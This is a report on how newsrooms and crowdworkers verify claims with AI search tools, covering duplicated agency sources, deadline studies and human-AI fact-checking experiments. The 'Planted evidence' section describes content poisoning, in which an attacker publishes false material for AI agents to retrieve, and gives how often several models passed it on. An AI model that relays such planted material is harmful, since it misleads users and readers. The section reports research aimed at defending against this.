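Sprawdzam To describes a rumour that a bridge has closed, which the authorities confirm an hour later. Until then, "not supported" would be the correct answer. A journalist who took it to mean "false" might debunk a true story, and drivers who believed the debunking would set off for a closed bridge. If the journalist took it to mean "not yet supported" instead, they would phone the authorities, who know whether the bridge is open before they announce it.

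The verdict also goes out of date, so the tool should show the time of the search next to it. If a reporter checks a claim at 10:05 and the story goes out at 11:30, someone should run the search again before publication, even if the claim passed. In the morning, sources may support an early report that a suspect is in custody, but police may deny it by lunchtime. Rolling news makes this harder because the article stays online, and readers will see the old claim long after the evidence has changed.

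The filters may sometimes leave no articles, so the share that support the claim is undefined. A tool shouldn't treat this result like zero supporting articles out of 20. When 20 relevant articles cover the subject and none supports the claim, that is a reason for suspicion if the claim is dramatic enough that reporters would have mentioned it. When the search finds no relevant articles, it provides no evidence either way. A newsroom tool should label that result "no relevant articles found", and a person should take over.

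The fact-checkers in the study judged claims on the evidence they had that day, not on what later turned out to be true. A system could match their verdicts perfectly and still approve a false claim that every outlet believed that morning, so a "supported" verdict from RealTiCheck doesn't verify a claim.

### When many articles have one source

RealTiCheck counts articles, so copies of a single report can change its verdict. Suppose the three articles supporting the claim about the bridge are all rewrites of the same news-agency story. The agency spoke to one police officer, who was wrong. In the next hour, 12 more outlets publish the story. The table shows what happens to the verdict if the other five articles stay the same.

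| How the articles are counted | Supporting articles | Share | At 25% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | Supported | Not supported |
| An hour later, with 12 more copies | 15 of 20 | 75% | Supported | Supported |
| With all 15 copies counted as one | 1 of 6 | 17% | Not supported | Not supported |

By the second search, the claim passes even the strict threshold, although nobody has learned anything new about the bridge since the first. A mainstream filter wouldn't prevent this, because large outlets often use the same agencies. It could make the problem worse by removing a local blog whose author had gone to look at the bridge.

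A correction has little effect on the count at first. If the agency withdraws its story and one outlet reports this, 15 of 21 articles, or 71%, still support the claim until the other outlets update theirs. A journalist who reads the newest article first will learn of the withdrawal, which the percentage doesn't show.

Software could group articles that share long passages or credit the same agency, and count each group once. This would catch direct copies, but an outlet that rewrites a story in its own words without naming its source would still look independent. Xie and Ni try to broaden the evidence instead. Their system, which corrects AI-written news summaries, consults the original article, Wikipedia and the open web, and uses two language models from different companies to look for contradictions. They compare this to the journalistic practice of confirming a fact with independent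 sources. But all three places may repeat the same source. A Wikipedia editor may have taken a figure from the same agency story as everyone else, and in the first hours of an event that story may be the only source available.

A journalist therefore still has to trace the supporting articles to their source. If they all lead back to one police officer, the next step is to phone someone else who would know, such as the company that maintains the bridge.

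### Planted evidence

People can also create false evidence on purpose. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker can mislead an AI agent just by publishing something false where the agent will find it, without hacking the agent or hiding instructions in a web page. Defences that look for hidden commands don't help, because the page contains none.

Planted articles can fool a system that counts articles, and a low threshold makes this easier. If eight genuine articles don't support a claim, three planted ones raise the share of supporting articles to 27% (3 of 11), enough to pass the 25% threshold. At a 75% threshold, the attacker would need 24. These figures assume that the planted articles appear in the search results and get through the filters. A mainstream filter should stop most of them, which may be a better reason to use one than its small effect on accuracy.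 Schlichtkrull also notes that misleading articles from different sources often appear in clusters, so several matching articles on unfamiliar websites are no reassurance.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases to find out how easily such material misleads them. In each case, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Schlichtkrull then repeated the test with a fact-check of the content, with a warning about the source, and with both. The table shows how often four of the models included the document.

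| Model | No help | With a fact-check | With a source warning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |

Without help, Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the 19 models, but it still passed on more than half of the documents. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may pass on fewer, but the source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19.

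This helps a news desk, which can research an outlet's owners and record before a claim appears and have the warning ready when the story breaks. People would have to do much of that research, at least for now, because the outlet profiles that language models wrote in Nichols and colleagues' study missed most of the facts in the human-written ones.

Source warnings may have a drawback that the experiment didn't measure. Every document in the experiment was an attack, so a model that rejected anything with a warning attached would have scored perfectly. In real breaking news, an outlet with a poor record is sometimes the first to publish something true, and a tool that discarded its report would leave the newsroom with no lead to follow up.

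## Deadlines and checking: studies from Israel, the Netherlands and Britain

A reporter covering breaking news may have no time to open the article behind a "supported" verdict. Rolling news, published continuously without a fixed daily deadline, can make almost any story feel that urgent, and many people believe it has led journalists to check less. Researchers tested this belief before AI search was common in newsrooms. They found fairly good evidence that reporters cross-check less when short of time, but much weaker evidence that checking has declined over the years.

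### Hurried stories and long-term decline

The belief about rolling news combines two independent claims. One is that journalists check hurried stories less than stories they have plenty of time for. The other is that they check less today than they did before news websites began publishing around the clock.

Researchers can test the claim about hurried stories by comparing many stories that had different amounts of time. An experiment in which editors set deadlines at random would be better, because otherwise difficult or risky stories tend to get more time. To test the claim about decline, they would have to measure the same behaviour in the same way in different years.

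What a study can show also depends on what it measures. Readers care most about errors, and researchers can count those. Thurman, in *Journalists in the UK*, cites research that found factual errors in 48% of American newspaper stories, 52% of Italian ones and 60% of Swiss ones, though many were minor, such as a misspelt name. Researchers would have to repeat such a count every few years to show whether accuracy was falling. Watching journalists or going back over their work shows how they check, but not whether they got the story right. Asking journalists for their opinions is the cheapest method, but it provides the least information about what they do.

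### Israel: the work behind 1,023 news items

The best evidence on hurried stories comes from an Israeli study, *A time of uncertainty* (Reich and Godler, 2014), which covered 1,023 items from television, radio, newspapers and news sites. Reich and Godler reconstructed the work behind each item step by step, then checked whether the time a reporter had correlated with how extensive and complex the work was.

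In a reconstruction, reporters answer questions about how they made a particular finished story: where the first information came from, whom they contacted next, and what they checked against another source. These questions are easier to answer accurately than a general one like "How often do you cross-check?" But the method depends on reporters' memory and honesty, and some may not want to admit using a press release almost unchanged.

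Reich and Godler looked at three periods: the time before the story was assigned, the time the reporter spent working on it, and the time between filing and publication. Time can run short in any of them. If a court publishes a judgment at ten in the morning and the desk assigns the story at four, most of the day has gone before the reporter starts. If the story goes online the minute the reporter files it, an editor has no time to question it first.

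When time was short, reporters cross-checked less and used fewer kinds of source. Public relations played a bigger part in their stories, while senior sources, ordinary citizens and leaks appeared less often. This is roughly what one would expect, because press officers answer the phone and have statements ready, while ministers may take all day to call back and ordinary witnesses, who have no press office, are harder to reach.

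AI search could relieve only some of this shortage. A hurried reporter with a good search tool might cite more documents in a story without quoting more people.

The correlation doesn't prove that lack of time caused the difference between quick and slow items, because part of the difference may come from the kind of story. A reporter can write up a council's notice about a road closure in 15 minutes and may see no reason to doubt it. An accusation of fraud needs more time and more checking.

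Cause and effect could also run the other way, because cross-checking makes an item take longer. One reporter might rewrite a press release in 20 minutes, while another phones a second source and waits an hour for an answer. This is mainly a problem for the time spent working on an item, and less so for the time before the assignment, which the reporter's later decisions can't change.

Still, time probably has some effect on checking, since a reporter with ten minutes left can't wait an hour for a call. The main uncertainty is how large the effect is, and an experiment with randomly assigned deadlines would be the best way to measure it.

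Reich and Godler call the reporter's schedule a "meta-constraint", meaning that it reflects other changes, such as smaller staffs and new technology. They also think technology has sped up news production in both necessary and unnecessary ways. If they are right, a tool that saves each reporter half an hour may do little for checking, because a publisher can respond by cutting staff or asking for more stories.

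### Why the Israeli study can't show a decline

Even if lack of time did cause the difference, it wouldn't follow that journalists check less than they used to. Whether they do also depends on how many stories are hurried and how easy it is to check them. The table shows this with invented figures. In each row, reporters cross-check a smaller share of hurried items than of other items.

| Situation | Hurried items, as a share of all items | Hurried items cross-checked | Other items cross-checked | All items cross-checked |
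|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty years ago | 50% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Today, if nothing has changed | 50% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Today, with more hurried items | 75% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Today, with more hurried items but easier checks | 75% | 60% | 90% | 67.5% |

A researcher who visited the newsroom in any of these situations would find that hurried items got less cross-checking, whether cross-checking overall had risen, fallen or stayed the same over the past twenty years.

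The last row is plausible. A reporter confirming a company director's name in 1990 might have had to phone an office or visit a library. Now the register may be online. Deadlines may have become shorter, but some checks have become much quicker, and AI search could speed up others. Reich and Godler's study compares stories with one another, so it can't show whether shorter deadlines or quicker checks had the larger effect.

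### When reporters choose to check

Reporters don't check everything, even when they have plenty of time. In *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications*, Barnoy and Reich (2019) used reconstruction interviews to compare items that reporters had verified with items they hadn't. They found that reporters chose what to verify mainly based on risk and opportunity.

The risk might be a libel suit or an embarrassing correction, and the opportunity might be a better detail that emerges from a call to confirm another. On this account, a reporter on deadline is more likely to skip the checks that seem least necessary and keep those that seem most important than to shorten every check a little. This is sensible as long as the reporter judges the risk correctly.

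AI search can make that judgement harder, because an answer that cites a court file looks safe even when the file doesn't support it. The invented quotation that got past Der Spiegel's checkers also looked safe.

Reporters may also see less opportunity in checking a citation than in phoning a new source, which can improve a story. Opening a citation usually just confirms a sentence they already have, and when it doesn't, they lose something they wanted to use. A newsroom that leaves the decision to each reporter should therefore expect citation checks to be skipped more readily than phone calls. This is an inference from Barnoy and Reich's finding, which concerned verification in general.

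### The Netherlands: whole shifts in eight newsrooms

For a study published in 2021, a researcher observed journalists at work in eight Dutch newsrooms, four online and four broadcast. Six were national and two regional. She chose newsrooms that had a round-the-clock news cycle and published most of their stories within 24 hours. Speed should be most likely to push out checking in newsrooms like these.

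The researcher sat diagonally behind one journalist for a shift of seven to ten hours, where she could see the screens. She had already studied the journalist's previous work and followed the news closely, so she had a good idea of what the journalist was looking for. She wrote down what the journalist did, such as scrolling or calling, and the kind of information they were gathering. Later she classified these actions as gathering context, checking facts, or completing a story with more detail or another point of view.

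Journalists checked facts throughout their shifts, mostly through quick searches for simple ones, such as the price of a special postage stamp or the name of a fish. They often compared a statement with an official website, and they asked the colleague at the next desk about a wide range of subjects. Those on current affairs desks also called experts about more complicated facts. When journalists couldn't confirm a detail, they sometimes left it out.

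The journalists mostly treated news agencies and other established media as reliable, and used information from well-known experts without checking it. At the two national online news desks in particular, journalists sometimes edited a story from outside without adding information of their own. The researcher couldn't tell whether they had judged the story reliable or forgotten to check it.

Online journalists also postponed some of the work by publishing the basic facts, then correcting or completing the story in updates as they gathered more information. The study describes this as a new way of pursuing reliability, in which readers see stages of the work that used to stay inside the newsroom. That reasonably describes the journalists' intentions, but it is too generous about the result. Readers who never return to the story see only the unchecked version, and other outlets may copy it.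 If that version contains a false quotation, an update an hour later doesn't undo the damage to the person misquoted.

The journalists were in less of a hurry than the idea of rolling news suggests, and the researcher found no constant need for speed. They sped up when an agency or a rival sent an alert, before a deadline, or before a newsroom meeting. The national online desks were the fastest. But all the journalists slowed down at some point in the day, usually after finishing their stories, and then looked through familiar websites or Twitter.

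This is compatible with the Israeli results, because a shortage of time can reduce cross-checking whenever it occurs, even if it occurs for only part of the day. Most of the Dutch journalists' work concerned scheduled events or stories that agencies had already reported, so they had the basic facts before they started. The study notes that earlier research linking immediacy to lower reliability looked mainly at breaking news, a fairly small part of what journalists do. A reporter might therefore check an AI tool's citations on most stories but not on the few urgent ones, where early reports are least dependable.

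### What the Dutch study leaves open

Eight newsrooms make a small sample, and the researcher didn't choose them at random. Access was hard to get, and her former students were the best way in. The newsrooms under the most pressure may have been the least willing to let her sit in all day.

Journalists may also check more when someone is watching. According to the study, the researcher's presence reminded them of their professional principles. This probably makes the newsrooms look more careful than they were. It also makes the less flattering observations more convincing, because if journalists passed on agency copy unchecked while a researcher was looking at their screens, they presumably do it when they are alone.

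The researcher noted the time only about every ten minutes and judged by eye whether someone was working faster. She could see that a journalist opened an official website, but not how carefully they read it. She studied how journalists tried to get facts right but did not test whether the published stories were accurate.

She concludes that the journalists' activities didn't support the idea of an increased tension between speed and reliability. Her observations do show that speed hadn't taken over in these newsrooms. But she had no similar observations from the same kind of newsroom before the web, so she couldn't show that the tension hadn't increased.

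Journalists in all eight newsrooms in the study searched their own outlet's archive for earlier stories. They often found this difficult because colleagues had tagged articles carelessly and the search function was poor, so many used Google instead. They also repeated searches for things they had found earlier but not saved. A good AI tool for searching the archive could save this time without shortening any checks.

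### Eleven minutes a day

In 2009, before AI tools arrived, Machill and Beiler found that journalists at newspapers, broadcasters and online outlets spent an average of only 11 minutes a day on checking.

In the example of a draft with 60 factual statements, a checker needed two minutes for each, so 11 minutes would be enough for only five of them. The median British journalist in Thurman's survey worked on ten items a week, or about two a day. If British journalists also spent 11 minutes a day on checking, like those in Machill and Beiler's study, each item would get five or six minutes. This estimate is rough because it combines different studies and years.

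The figure also depends on what counts as checking. A reporter who calls a witness for a quotation may confirm the time of an accident in the same conversation, and an observer could easily record the whole call as interviewing. Journalists therefore probably spent more than 11 minutes on verification, but there is no sign that they routinely spent hours on it.

In newsrooms that never thoroughly checked every sentence, a realistic danger of AI search is that it will replace the few checks reporters do make. Those are mostly quick searches for simple facts, which a search tool appears to have done already.

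### Agency copy and press releases

Newsrooms also published a lot of other people's work long before they had AI. In 2008 the Cardiff researchers Lewis, Williams and Franklin found that 49% of items in British quality newspapers relied mainly on agency copy or other media. When they included public relations material, 60% of newspaper items and 34% of broadcast news items came wholly or mainly from such sources, according to Thurman. In 2006, as many as 40% of stories in the quality papers and on radio and television news drew at least partly on public relations material.

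A newspaper that uses agency copy relies on the agency's check instead of making its own, which is different from publishing without verification. The agency has its own reporters and editors, and it can spread the cost of checking a story across hundreds of customers.

A press release is weaker evidence because, even if its author checked every figure, the figures were chosen to suit the organisation that paid for it. Thurman quotes Robert Peston, the BBC's former business and economics editor, complaining that newspapers fill up with reports of spurious surveys from public relations firms because such reports save time and money.

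Because of these habits, copies of a single report are common in the archives that AI tools search. If about half the items in several newspapers come mainly from agencies or other media, many articles that seem separate will share a source.

Trusting an AI answer also differs from trusting a news agency. An agency says that its reporters obtained the information, and it can issue a correction to everyone who used it. An AI search tool has done no reporting, so a newsroom that trusts its answers as much as agency copy is relying on a check that may never have taken place.

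### Britain: is it ever right to publish unverified information?

Two large surveys asked British journalists about publishing unverified information, one in December 2015 and the other between September and November 2023. The wording of the question changed between them. *UK Journalists in the 2020s* (Thurman, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) reports the later survey.

| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
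| Practice in question | "Publishing stories with unverified content" | "Publishing or broadcasting stories with information that is not yet verified" |
| Context given | An important story | None |
| Journalists who answered | 667 | 1,130 |
| Would not approve under any circumstances | 75% | 69% |
| Justified on occasion | 24% | 31% |
| Always justified | 1% | Less than 1% |

The share who could see some justification rose from 25% to 31%. If both samples were simple random ones, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the increase, and the real rise would probably be between 2 and 10 percentage points.

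The change in wording makes the comparison less certain. "Not yet verified" suggests that someone will verify the information soon, which may make it easier to accept. The 2015 question referred to an important story, which may also have made people more willing to make an exception to a rule. The two differences could roughly cancel out, or one could account for most of the rise.

The samples also differ. Freelancers made up 17% of the journalists in 2015 and 28% in 2023, although freelancers and staff had broadly similar views on such practices in the later survey. About 8% of the journalists invited in 2015 completed the survey. The 2023 response rate was at least 6.9%, and probably somewhat higher because many invitations never arrived. Journalists who answer a long questionnaire about their profession may take its rules more seriously than those who don't.

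Thurman and colleagues suggest that the 2023 answers may reflect the speed of the news cycle, the use of material from the public, and the copying of stories from other websites, though the survey didn't test these explanations. Journalists may instead have become less attached to absolute rules. In 2015, 94% agreed that they should always follow professional codes, whatever the situation. In 2023, only about 60% agreed with a similar statement, though the wording of that question had changed too. But journalists hadn't become more permissive about everything, as the share who thought it could be right to pay for confidential information fell from 51% to 45%.

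### Who was willing in 2015

In 2015, there was no statistically significant difference between journalists who worked online and those who didn't in their willingness to publish unverified information, even though those who worked only online handled nearly three times as many items a week as those who didn't work online at all. If constant deadlines made journalists more willing to publish unverified information, those who worked online should have been more willing than the rest.

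Thurman warns against taking too much comfort from this, because people adapt to new conditions and may not notice that their standards have slipped. Online and print journalists could share an opinion about publishing unverified information but disagree about what counts as unverified.

Seniority made a clearer difference. First Draft's *1 in 4 UK journalists believe it is 'justified' to publish unverified content* reports that a third of senior managers could see some justification for doing so, compared with 18% of junior managers and 27% of journalists without a management role. Thurman told First Draft the result was "puzzling". Senior managers may have had to make such decisions in an emergency, when waiting for certainty could also do harm. But they also write the rules and set the example, so a newsroom that wants reporters to open every AI citation can't assume that its most senior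 editors will be the strictest about checking.

The same article gives figures of 17% for broadcast journalists and 24% for print journalists. Only 68 people in the survey worked exclusively in broadcasting, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### What an opinion does not show

A journalist who says in a survey that it is sometimes right to publish unverified information may never have done it. They may have been thinking of a warning about a gunman, which a broadcaster would reasonably pass on with the words "police have not confirmed this". Their answer doesn't show whether they meant a case like this or publishing a rumour as fact.

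Journalists who would never approve of publishing unverified material may do so every day without realising. The Dutch journalists who passed on agency stories probably wouldn't have described them as unverified, and a reporter who copies a quotation from an AI answer with a citation may not think of it as unverified either. The 69% who disapproved in 2023 is therefore not the share of journalists who check everything they publish, and the rise from 25% to 31% doesn't show that more unverified stories appeared.

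Some evidence of how journalists work comes from their own accounts. Thurman cites earlier research that found a "relatively loose culture of corroboration" in live blogs, pages that a newsroom updates continuously during an event. An online journalist at BBC World News said that competition to publish first had weakened the two-source rule, but that the emphasis had begun to shift back towards accuracy. A deputy editor at a regional paper told the trade publication Press Gazette that hurrying to finish stories had caused errors and brought in complaints. These accounts show that haste causes errors in some newsrooms, but not how often.

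### Less time, but not more stories

In a 2015 survey, 86% of British journalists with at least five years' experience said that the time available for researching stories had decreased, and more than a third said that it had decreased a lot. *Major new report on UK journalism launched at City* (City St George's, 2016) mentions the growth of online work as a possible reason. In the same survey, 64% said that time limits strongly influenced their work.

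Agreement among so many journalists is hard to dismiss, but they were relying on memory. Those who answered the questions about change had worked in the profession for an average of more than 20 years. Their own jobs had probably changed in that time, and a reporter who has become an editor may have less time for research for that reason alone.

The surveys don't show the expected increase in the number of stories. British journalists produced a median of ten items a week in 2015, slightly below the median of 12 in a study of 21 other countries between 2007 and 2011. A British survey in 2012 found a median of three stories a day, or about 15 in a five-day week. The comparisons are rough, and Thurman suggests output may already have risen by the time of the earlier studies, since many newspapers were fully online by 2000. Journalists may also have lost research time to other work, such as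 producing the same story in several formats.

A few journalists without management duties worked far above the median, producing, processing or editing 75 items a week. Over five eight-hour days, this leaves about half an hour for each item, including the writing. A tweet or a short update takes less time, but an investigation takes far more. Such workloads are unusual, but they make it much easier to understand why a journalist might skip a check.

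### Before and after AI search

Together, the studies make it likely that reporters cross-check less when they run short of time. The Israeli study is large and covers four media, and its result agrees with what journalists say about their own work. But it covers only one country and can't separate the effect of time from the effect of an easy story. The Dutch study suggests that the problem is concentrated in certain hours and stories.

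The evidence for a long-term decline is mainly journalists' recollections and a modest change in their opinions. The studies from 2008 and 2009 suggest that the level of checking was already low, since much copy came from elsewhere and dedicated checking took only minutes a day. Checking may well have declined since then, but none of these studies measured the same conduct in the same way at two times.

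The studies also provide little evidence about AI. The Israeli reporters in 2014 and the Dutch journalists in the 2021 study weren't using today's search tools. In the later British survey, conducted in late 2023, only 7% of journalists worked in newsrooms that produced news text automatically. It covered that kind of automation, but not how people check AI search results.

AI search could lead to more checking or less. Suppose a reporter has an hour for a story and spends 25 minutes finding documents, 10 minutes checking and 25 minutes writing. A tool that cuts the search to 5 minutes saves 20. If the reporter spends all of that on checking, checking time triples to 30 minutes. If the editor instead asks for three stories every two hours, up from two, each story still gets only 10 minutes of checking. And if the reporter treats the tool's citations as a completed check, they may skip even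 those 10 minutes.

Researchers could adapt the Israeli method to find out which of these happens. For each published item, they would ask the reporter when the assignment came in, whether they used AI search, which cited pages they opened, and what they cross-checked. Server logs could confirm some of the answers. Repeating the study every year would show whether reporters checked less as they got used to the tool. None of the research on rolling news could show whether that happened with the web.

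## Experiments on people who check claims with AI help

Field studies of journalists on deadline record how they work but rarely show whether anyone accepted a false answer. In an experiment, researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they can measure people's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. AI help tends to make people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong, and these effects can cancel out in an average. Most participants so far have been crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, and few have been journalists.

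### ChatGPT's explanations and Wikipedia passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with 80 crowdworkers, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, on subjects covered in Wikipedia. The claims came from a game in which people try to fool each other, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

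The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search model had ranked highest, and the third instead saw a short explanation with a verdict from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

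ChatGPT's verdicts, based on the same ten paragraphs, were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims ChatGPT got right and claims it got wrong, including for groups that never saw its verdicts.

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
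| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |

The two approximate figures are weighted averages of the split results and could be off by a point or two.

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and they took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no evidence and were mostly guessing. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that an explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages.

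Giving people the passages as well as the explanation didn't reliably protect them from ChatGPT's errors. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation. In such small groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. They may not have read much of the passages, because the ten paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words, far too many to read carefully in under three minutes, even with the keywords highlighted.

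ChatGPT alone was slightly more accurate than the people who read its explanations (78% against 74%). These readers rejected about one in eight of its correct verdicts and accepted about two in three of its wrong ones.

GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a current one would make fewer mistakes, which would make explanations look even better on average. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, those who read explanations would score about 84% and those who read passages about 78%. The explanation readers would still miss more of the model's errors.

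### When the AI is right 95 times in 100

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI tool checks 100 claims and gets 95 right. If the user rejects an answer, the newsroom looks into the claim and corrects any error before publication. If the user accepts the answer, the newsroom publishes the claim. The last column shows how often the user's decision was right.

| User | AI errors rejected | Right answers rejected | Errors published | User's accuracy |
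|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| Rejects a tenth of the errors | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 95.5% |
| Rejects half of the errors | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 97.5% |
| Rejects half of the errors and is too suspicious | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 92.5% |

The user who rejects a tenth of the errors publishes almost twice as many errors as the user who rejects half, but their accuracy differs by only two percentage points. The suspicious user has the lowest accuracy in the table, but no other user publishes fewer errors. A newsroom loses time if it needlessly looks into five true claims, but publishing a false one can lead to a correction or a lawsuit.

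A more accurate tool may also bring less benefit than expected, because users may check its answers less carefully. Suppose an older version got 90 of 100 claims right and users rejected half of its 10 errors, so the newsroom published 5. If the new version makes only 5 errors but users reject just a tenth of them, the newsroom publishes 4.5 on average, almost as many as before.

Looking for rare errors is also tedious. At two minutes per claim, checking all 100 takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and even a perfect checker finds only one error every 40 minutes. Errors were more common in the main experiments because researchers need plenty of wrong answers to study. The AI was wrong about 22% of the claims in Si and colleagues' experiment and about 40% to 50% in the two larger ones that followed. If people check less when a tool is usually right, they may be less careful in a newsroom than in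 these experiments.

### Ten versions of one test

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's work help people and which mislead them. Online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and they could search the web themselves.

The assistant divided each sentence into claims, searched the web and picked out quotations. It then explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Jain and colleagues had ten groups of about 70 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The researchers concentrated on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. It was right on only 60% of these, while people without help were right 69% of the time.

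Only one version clearly raised average accuracy, to 73%. It showed people the search results and selected quotations, but not the assistant's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people using this version were 79% accurate, against 71% without help. When it was wrong, they were 64% accurate, against 61.5% without help, a difference small enough to be chance. The improvement seems to have come from the quotations, because search results alone had no clear effect.

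People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached about 85% accuracy when the assistant was right, the best result of any group. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, even though the screen had warned them that the evidence and verdict could mislead. People who saw only the verdict and a confidence score also did worse when the assistant was wrong, although the score was never above 62% for the sentences it got wrong.

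The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped, and the version that showed everything, including the confidence score, lowered average accuracy on the difficult sentences. Professional fact-checkers are more practised than crowdworkers, so a tool that helps crowdworkers may help them little or even hinder them.

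### Opening the evidence with five minutes per claim

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Copenhagen that recorded whether people opened the evidence. The researchers gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same screen. The verdicts came from a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and half were wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. After five minutes the evidence disappeared and they had to decide.

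About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened neither document for any claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments that put the evidence behind links to other websites. People opened a source only 22–28% of the time in one and about 7% of the time in another, even though the second concerned health. Putting the documents on the same screen probably made people much more likely to open them. The task may also have helped, since people who are told to check facts have more reason to look.

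Even so, participants used 36% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73% of the right ones. Reporters could therefore open nearly every source, according to a newsroom's server logs, and still publish many of the tool's mistakes.

Written explanations led people to open less evidence. Of those who saw only the verdict and the score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who also got an explanation. But the explanations didn't significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. The explanations pointed to particular phrases in the documents, which may have helped people notice when the AI had misread them.

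The experiment can't show the effect of time pressure, because everyone had the same time limit. The limit also wasn't very tight. Sessions averaged 30 minutes, including instructions and a questionnaire, so people typically spent less than four minutes on a claim.

People can also check in ways that don't help. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with chatbots, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still relied on wrong answers. Some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. When a chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it had a warm manner, which is a good reason to give a newsroom tool a matter-of-fact manner.

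### Experiments with journalists

None of these experiments gave journalists AI-retrieved evidence under a deadline and counted how many wrong answers they accepted. This is the biggest gap in the research, because experience and deadlines could change the results in opposite directions.

The closest experiment is a role-play about deepfakes, which are manipulated or AI-made recordings. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes how 24 American journalists decided whether to publish videos in invented breaking-news situations, with access to a detection tool the researchers had built. Most turned first to traditional methods, such as calling people they knew, and used the tool when they ran into obstacles, including lack of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have serious social or political effects,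 which fits what reporters told researchers about choosing checks by risk. A few relied too much on the tool, especially when it confirmed their first impression. The journalists judged only videos, and the summary gives no error rates.

Experience seems to change how much explanations help. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024), written explanations helped lay people identify false information but didn't help journalists, according to a summary in *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025). The study had 27 journalists, according to the research institute BIFOLD, and that is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

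The follow-up, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), compared ratings with no explanation, with highlighted text, and with a written explanation. The 406 participants included both crowdworkers and journalists. Human fact-checkers wrote the explanations to imitate the best that an AI tool could produce. Median accuracy was higher with written explanations in both groups, but individual results varied much more. People found explanations useful and clear, but they didn't consistently improve accuracy and could make people overconfident.

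Journalists' approval of a tool is poor evidence that it works. *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (2025) asked 103 journalists to rate an AI system that breaks a claim into ten questions, searches the web and writes an article with a verdict. About 93% rated the process at least adequately trustworthy, and 81% considered its summaries at least as credible and rigorous as those of human fact-checkers. The system was about 70% accurate on a mixed set of claims, even though the test counted near misses, such as "mostly true" for "true", as correct and left out two difficult types of claim. The journalists rated finished examples and didn't have to find the system's mistakes. The system took 15 to 16 minutes per claim, which is too slow for much breaking news.

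*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) is a very small study that gives an idea of how professionals miss errors. Two journalists used AI to turn articles into scripts for short videos. An editor found six major and eight minor errors in the scripts, and the AI had introduced four of the major and five of the minor ones. Most were faults of style or content, such as empty dialogue, so they don't measure how well the journalists checked facts. But one journalist left the meaningless phrase "training my own railings" in a script, explaining, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

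### What professional fact-checkers want to see

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten professional fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in the summer of 2024. They were fairly relaxed about tools that suggest claims to check, since a poor suggestion does little harm. They wanted much more from a tool that finds evidence or gives a verdict:

- Primary sources, whereas automated systems tend to use news articles and Wikipedia.
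- The search terms, the places searched and the reasons for choosing each source, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the check.
- The exact passage, video frame or moment in a recording that supports the verdict.
- The reason for any doubt, including what evidence is missing, so that they know whom to call.
- Who made the tool and what data they trained it on. A Nigerian journalist had found that most tools couldn't understand African accents.

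An American journalist said she would still open every source to "make sure it says what the AI says it says". Pointing her to the exact sentence makes this check much quicker, because she can go straight to it and read the surrounding text.

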